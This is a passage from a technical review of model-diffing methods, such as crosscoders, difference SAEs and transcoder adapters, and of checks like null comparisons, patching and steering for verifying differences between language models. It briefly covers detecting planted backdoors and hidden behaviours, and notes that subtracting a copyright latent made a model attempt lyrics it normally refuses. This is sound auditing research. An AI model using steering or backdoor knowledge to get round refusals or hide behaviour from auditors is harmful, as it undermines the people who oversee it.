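A language model then sorted the adapter latents by what activated them. Around 48% looked like features found in any language model, 37% concerned technical content such as mathematics or code, and only 9% related directly to reasoning behaviour. The average response was originally 7,216 tokens long. Removing the reasoning latents shortened it by 4,422 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Removing the general-language latents shortened it by 2,240 tokens but lowered accuracy by almost as much, 2.7 points. The apparently general-language latents therefore also contribute to what reasoning training achieved.

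Hu and colleagues also traced the model's habit of hesitating with words such as "wait" to about 5,600 latents, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these latents more than halved response length, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same latents in the real fine-tuned model also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy. Much of the computation behind the hesitation ran through the base model's weights.

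The adapters cannot show what changed in attention, because the combined model copies the fine-tuned model's attention layers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the adapters also cannot distinguish a new computation from an old one whose output is slightly rotated or rescaled. If fine-tuning simply made every MLP output 5% stronger, the adapters would need latents for everything the MLPs do, and most of these would look like ordinary language features. Some of the 48% could have arisen this way. The training text consisted of reasoning transcripts, so the adapters may miss changes that appear only in other text.

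### Choosing a method

No study has tested all these methods on the same models, and several of the results come from a single pair of models. The choices below are therefore starting points.

| Kind of training | Method to try first | Supporting result | What it may miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad chat training | Difference SAE with BatchTopK | Closed 88% of the behavioural gap in Gemma, against 60% for a crosscoder | Whether a feature is new or only stronger |
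| Narrow training on an unknown subject | Activation Difference Lens, then Delta-Crosscoder | Similar scores for false facts and emergent misalignment | Changes too varied to show up in an average or in a few latents |
| A preference learned from unrelated data | Activation Difference Lens with an agent | Scored higher than Delta-Crosscoder | Which features carry the preference |
| A backdoor | Difference SAE, or a crosscoder with designated shared latents | Kumar's best latent had its strongest activations only on triggered inputs | Everything, if the trigger is absent from the text |
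| Reasoning training | Transcoder adapters | Traced hesitation to about 2.5% of latents | Changes in attention |
| Separate training of two models | Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Recovered the most exclusive concepts in artificial data | How many differences there are, since the researcher sets the number of exclusive latents |

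## Testing whether an attributed difference is real

Every method returns a list of candidate latents, some of which will not reflect a real difference between the models. Each check below rules out a different error, so a latent that passes one can still fail another.

### Null comparisons

A null comparison runs the whole procedure on two models with no relevant difference and counts the latents that the procedure still identifies as different. The choice of models determines which errors the count includes.

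| Null pair | Where the reported differences come from |
|---|---|
| Two identical copies | The dictionary and its training |
| A base model before and after more pre-training | The dictionary, and the general drift of a model under further training |
| Two chat models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds | The dictionary, and randomness in fine-tuning |
| A base model and a version fine-tuned on similar text without the behaviour under study | The dictionary, and everything else that fine-tuning teaches |

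Comparing two identical copies of a model is the easiest test, and Delta-Crosscoder passed it, as described earlier. The test is harder when the two models differ in irrelevant ways. In the control for stage-wise diffing, for example, a model without the backdoor produced a higher share of suspicious-looking latents than the model with it.

Researchers can use the counts to estimate how many differences are false. In a hypothetical example, a crosscoder labels 120 latents as exclusive to the chat model, with a cut-off of 0.9 for the relative decoder norm. Researchers then train the same crosscoder on five null pairs, using the same text, dictionary size and cut-off, and get 14, 21, 17, 23 and 15 exclusive latents. The average is 18, so they should expect about 18 of the 120 (15%) to be false. Repeating the count at higher cut-offs shows how much a stricter rule would help.

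| Cut-off | Real comparison | Average null comparison | Expected false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.98 | 25 | 0.4 | 2% |

This estimate assumes that the null pair's activations differ by about as much overall as the real pair's. If the real pair differs more, the method has more difference to misattribute, and the estimate is too low. Researchers can check the assumption by comparing the average length of $x^F - x^B$ for the two pairs.

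Counting exclusive latents does not work for the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves the same number of them for any pair of models. Researchers would instead have to count how many of those latents pass a later test.

To judge a single latent, researchers can compare its score with the highest score in each null run. If the top latent in the real comparison came from the same process as the null runs, the chance that its score would be higher than the top scores from all $K$ null runs is $1/(K+1)$. That chance is 17% with five null runs, and lowering it to 5% requires 19. Training one crosscoder took Jiralerspong and Bricken about a day on an H100 GPU, so 19 null runs would take almost three weeks on one such GPU.

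Some null comparisons need no retraining. To test whether four models use a single dictionary in the same way, *SharedSAE* shuffles which latent in one model corresponds to which in another, but only among latents that fire about equally often. It does this 100 times, recalculating each statistic after each shuffle. When each model selects its own 128 latents for a token, all four have about 59 in common, compared with about 3 after shuffling.

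Another statistic measures how evenly the four models use a latent, with 4 meaning perfectly evenly. The real value is 3.88, but shuffling still gives 3.65, so the high value is not strong evidence of sharing. The shuffle only exchanges latents with similar firing rates, so usage stays nearly even whether or not the latents correspond.

### Repeat runs

Retraining the same joint dictionary with a different seed shows whether a latent was found by chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five Dedicated Feature Crosscoders on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Three reserved 5% of the latents for each model and differed only in their seeds, while the other two reserved 3% and 1%.

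| Subject of the latent | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Found | Found | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Found | Found | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending as a "debt trap" | – | Found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's political status | – | – | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | – | – | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
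| South China Sea | – | – | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Anthropic describes the Communist Party latent as independently rediscovered in five out of five runs. Two of those runs also changed the size of the reserved sets, so only three are strict repeats. Even five out of five leaves some doubt, because a latent that turned up in only 55% of runs would still appear in all five about one time in twenty.

The result also depends on what counts as finding the same latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken list the latents by their written descriptions. In one run, the Communist Party latent fired on text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China. In another, the latent's description covered authoritarian regimes in general, including Russia, Cuba, Ethiopia and North Korea. These may be different features with a common theme. Since every run used the same two models, a stricter test could require high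 cosine similarity between the latents' decoder vectors from different runs.

The narrower latents changed from run to run, but each of the three 5% runs found several about Chinese politics. SAEs trained on a single model are similarly unstable, often because they divide the same subspace in different ways. It is therefore safer to say that Qwen represents Chinese politics in a distinctive way than that it has a distinctive Taiwan feature.

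This check is needed even when dictionaries have similar reconstruction quality. Three training runs in *SharedSAE* explained shares of variance within 0.3 percentage points of each other, but dictionaries that match this closely can still contain many different latents.

Repeat runs also cannot reveal an error that occurs in every run. If an L1 penalty shrinks a weak base vector to zero, it will probably do so with any seed, so the latent will consistently look specific to the fine-tuned model even though it isn't.

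### Carrying a latent into the other model

A test that bypasses the dictionary can catch such repeated errors. Jiralerspong and Bricken use model stitching, here meaning a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's. They train the map on separate data from the crosscoder's. To test a latent from Llama, they:

1. apply the map to its Llama decoder vector, which gives a vector for Qwen;
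2. steer Llama with the original vector and Qwen with the mapped one, using three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and ten increasing strengths;
3. ask Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the two changes in behaviour are, from 1 to 5;
4. subtract the rating from 6 to get the exclusivity score.

A score of 1 means the latent's effect carried over almost perfectly, and 5 means it did not carry over at all. For instance, a latent for legal time limits and problems made both models fixate on the word "problem", so it scored 1.

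In one test, researchers sampled 500 latents of each type from a standard crosscoder and a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. They kept only those that were active and interpretable and had a clear steering effect in their own model. The dedicated latents' scores clustered at 5. The standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents split into two groups, with many more scoring 1. Shared latents scored almost the same in both crosscoders, so the gap does not come from the judge rating one crosscoder's latents more generously overall.

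The Communist Party and American exceptionalism latents both scored 5. In a further test with 30 prompts per latent, steering changed the expected opinions in the latent's own model and had almost no effect in the other model.

A score of 5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a transfer can fail for other reasons. A random sample of Llama latents with perfect scores included latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included latents for leap years and installing software on Ubuntu. Both models very likely have all of these concepts. Claude also flagged 251 Qwen latents and 351 Llama latents as important for safety. Most concerned general subjects that appeared in both reserved sets, such as violence, sexual content and hacking. The two models refuse requests about these subjects in similar ways, so Jiralerspong and Bricken regard many of these latents as possible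 false positives.

One possible reason for failed transfers is the formula for mapping a vector. If the map is $T(x) = Wx + b$, adding a decoder vector $d$ to an activation changes the mapped activation by

$$T(x+d) - T(x) = Wd$$

The offset $b$ cancels, but the paper's formula uses $Wd + b$ as the steering vector. A large offset would push every mapped vector in the same direction, whatever the latent represents. In two of the five examples that Jiralerspong and Bricken print, for floating islands and legal time limits, the steered Qwen repeats that "the user is the user". A common offset could cause this repetition, but so could steering too strongly.

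The latents labelled as shared can provide a false-alarm rate. If 20% of them scored 5, for example, roughly 20% of the latents wrongly labelled as exclusive should also score 5.

The score is less useful for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Their activation spaces are usually so similar that the map would barely change most vectors. The base model's later layers may also respond to a vector that its earlier layers never produce, so a new feature could score 1.

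### Checking that shared latents are shared

A comparison can also miss a real difference when a latent labelled as shared represents different things in the two models. This is hard to notice in a jointly trained crosscoder, because each latent fires on the same tokens in both models by construction.

*SharedSAE* deals with this by measuring agreement between models twice, first with the four models' activations jointly selecting which latents fire (joint selection), then with each model's activations selecting them separately (solo selection). The table shows the median correlation between a latent's strengths in different models, for this dictionary and for one trained with an earlier method, SPARC.

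| Dictionary | Joint selection | Solo selection |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.43 |

With joint selection alone, SPARC would look like the better shared dictionary. Its median of zero overstates the problem, though, because thousands of rarer latents pulled it down. On a typical token, the four models still shared 49 of their 128 SPARC latents. The agreement was concentrated in about 7,600 frequently used latents.

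The same audit shows how too little text can create exclusive latents. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed specific to one model, meaning that only that model selected them on at least 0.1% of tokens. With 100,000 tokens, the picture changed:

- 305 were still specific to one model;
- 497 turned out to be used by several models;
- 593 fell below the threshold in every model.

The threshold was only 20 firings in the smaller sample, so chance could easily put a latent above it in one model and below it in another. Suppose a latent fires at exactly the threshold rate in all four models, and their counts vary independently. Each model then has about an even chance of passing, so about a quarter of the time exactly one model passes and the latent looks specific to it.

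A final test measured the encoder's raw responses, without the selection step, for the 66 model-specific latents whose strengths correlated weakly across models or could not be compared. Of these, 41 also responded in other models, and one more responded weakly in them. Only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in a single model. For 21 of them that model was Gemma, whose activations are on a very different scale from the others', so even these differences may partly reflect the method.

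The swap readout described earlier allows a similar audit of a crosscoder trained on a base model and its fine-tuned version, because it calculates each latent's strength from one version's activations at a time. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead tested their shared latents by steering. They took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic, found the ten shared latents closest to it, and averaged those latents' Qwen vectors, giving more weight to the closest. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic too. The original vector came from outside the crosscoder and had a cosine similarity of at most 0.38 with any latent, so the test did not just reproduce something the dictionary had already learned.

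A latent can have the same meaning in different models but affect their outputs differently. In *SharedSAE*, scores for how clearly a description fits a latent had a correlation above 0.9 across models, but scores for the latent's effect on the output had a correlation of only 0.48.

### Patching chat latents into the base model

The checks so far ask whether a difference exists in the activations. Minder and colleagues tested whether the differences found by their crosscoders matter for behaviour. They took the base model's activation at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, added the contributions of a set $S$ of latents, and fed the result into the chat model's remaining layers:

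$$x_S = x^B + \sum_{i\in S} f_i\, d_i^F$$

They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's. With no latents added, the divergence is the full gap caused by using base activations. Adding a useful set of latents should reduce it. The test used 512 conversations with answers generated by the chat model.

Replacing the base contributions of all latents with their chat contributions reduced the gap by 59% over whole answers, with either the L1 or the BatchTopK crosscoder. It reduced the gap by 78% on the second to tenth tokens. The gap is more than three times as large on these early tokens as over whole answers, because they largely determine what kind of answer follows.

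Minder and colleagues next tested whether the relative decoder norm identifies the latents responsible for the gap. They ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by this norm and patched in the top and bottom halves separately. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the early-token gap by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. The 1,588 latents in the top half, about 2% of the dictionary, therefore account for much of the 78%.

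In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking failed. The two halves did equally well over whole answers, and the bottom half did better on early tokens. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead produced a top half almost as effective as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder therefore contained useful latents, but ranking by decoder length did not identify them.

The BatchTopK result could look better than it is because the formula adds each latent's chat contribution without removing its base contribution. If the experiment did exactly this, it counted any feature already in the base activation twice. Latents with a lower relative norm have longer base vectors, so this double counting would worsen the bottom half's result more. The formula may just be shorthand, because the version for all latents does remove the base contributions.

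Much of the behavioural difference also remained in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's error, leaving out everything the latents capture about the chat model. Over whole answers, this reduced the difference slightly more than the latents did, but on early tokens it did more than twice as badly as the latents. The crosscoders therefore capture how the chat model begins an answer much better than how it continues. Fine-tuning may still have changed a behaviour that appears later in an answer, even if no latent matches it.

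Patching a group of latents gives little evidence about any one of them. To test a single latent, researchers could patch it in alone on text where it fires, then repeat the test with a random vector of equal length. If both reduce the gap between the models equally, the latent's direction has no special importance.

### What steering can show

Steering tests one latent at a time and is most informative when both adding and subtracting the latent change the model's behavior. Subtracting the copyright latent in GPT-OSS-20B made the model attempt song lyrics it would normally refuse to provide, and adding it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Anthropic reports that adding the American exceptionalism latent changed Llama's answers but subtracting it had no notable effect. The latent can cause claims of American exceptionalism, but there is less evidence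 that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it.

Neither result shows that fine-tuning created the feature. Let $G$ stand for everything the model computes after the steered layer. Adding $\alpha d$ to an activation $x$ changes the output by

$$G(x + \alpha d) - G(x)$$

The effect of steering depends on the direction and the later layers, so steering can change a model's output even if the model never produces that direction by itself. Having the feature means producing the direction without steering, so researchers must measure the base model's activations as well as steer it.

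| Direction present in base activations? | Does steering the base model work? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both models have the feature and can use it |
| Yes | No | The feature is old, but fine-tuning changed how later layers use it |
| No | Yes | Fine-tuning made the model produce a direction that later layers could already use |
| No | No | Both the feature and its use may be new |

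Kassem and colleagues tested the original models only by steering them, which is not enough to distinguish an old feature from a newly produced direction.

Even a direction that is completely absent from the base model can have several possible origins. Anthropic notes that its method cannot show whether a behaviour came from a deliberate training decision or arose unintentionally from the data. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning without the suspected examples and see whether the feature still appears.

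### Models with a planted change

Model organisms let researchers check whether a method finds a change they planted. Delta-Crosscoder found the planted change in all ten model organisms that Kassem and colleagues tested. But a method could find the change simply by reporting many latents, so a benchmark must also count false discoveries.

Kassem and colleagues report false-positive rates of 0% for their own method, 40% for a crosscoder with designated shared latents and 60% for standard BatchTopK crosscoders. These figures are the percentage of model organisms in which each method found nothing useful, which would normally be called a miss rate. A false positive would be a reported latent unrelated to the planted change. Kassem and colleagues examined three latents per model and say that in most cases only the highest-ranked one caused the behaviour. In those cases, two of the three reported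 latents are false positives, even though the method succeeded on that model.

When they had the model organism's own fine-tuning data, Kassem and colleagues included it in the training text by default. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference, but an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour should rely only on results obtained without it.

A benchmark also needs a simple baseline, because a dictionary is of limited use for discovery if reading the models' answers reveals the same differences. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one. A language model reads a response from model A and several from model B, then lists properties found in A's response but in none of B's. Using several responses from B filters out some accidental differences. The language model then summarises these lists in batches and estimates how much more often each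 property occurs in one model's responses than in the other's.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an improved baseline of this kind with an SAE-based method on whether the differences they report generalise, and on how interesting and abstract those differences are. The baseline performed about as well and usually found more abstract differences. A dictionary may therefore offer little advantage over reading two models' answers when the goal is to find out how their behaviour differs.

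Looking inside the models has a clearer advantage when the behaviour does not appear in the answers, as in the neuron audit described earlier. A benchmark of that kind also needs models with no hidden behaviour, to measure how often an auditor wrongly reports one.

### A worked checklist for one latent

Suppose a BatchTopK crosscoder learns a latent that fires when a user says something false. The results in the table are hypothetical, and each row applies only if the latent has passed the checks above it.

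| Check | Result | What researchers can now say |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder lengths | Relative norm of 0.96 | "The crosscoder labels this latent as exclusive to the chat model." |
| Null comparisons | 60 latents score at least 0.95, against 3 in an average null run | "About 5% of latents with scores this high are probably false." |
| Repeat runs | Same direction and firing pattern with five out of five seeds | "The method finds this difference reliably." |
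| Latent Scaling on new text | Error ratio of 0.06, reconstruction ratio of 0.10 | "The base model's activations contain little of this direction on the text tested." |
| Patching | Closes 12% of the gap on false statements, against 1% for a random vector | "The latent helps to explain why the chat model responds differently to false statements." |
| Steering in the chat model | Subtracting it stops corrections, and adding it makes the model "correct" true statements | "Changing this latent changes whether the chat model corrects users." |

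The exclusivity score is missing because it is poorly suited to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Auditing the shared latents still matters, since a shared latent with a similar direction might represent the same concept in other contexts.

The table doesn't show that fine-tuning created a feature for false statements. The researchers should look for the direction in text where the base model might use it, such as novels in which one character corrects another. If the base model's activations on that text contain the direction at 70% of its usual strength in the chat model, the feature existed before fine-tuning, and the accurate claim would be that the chat model also uses it in conversations.

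If the direction is absent there too, the researchers can say that they found no sign of the feature in the base model, and list the kinds of text they tried. To say that particular training examples produced the feature, they would have to fine-tune the base model again without those examples, using several seeds. If the latent disappears each time but remains when they instead remove an equal number of unrelated examples, they can say that training on the suspected examples caused the feature to appear.
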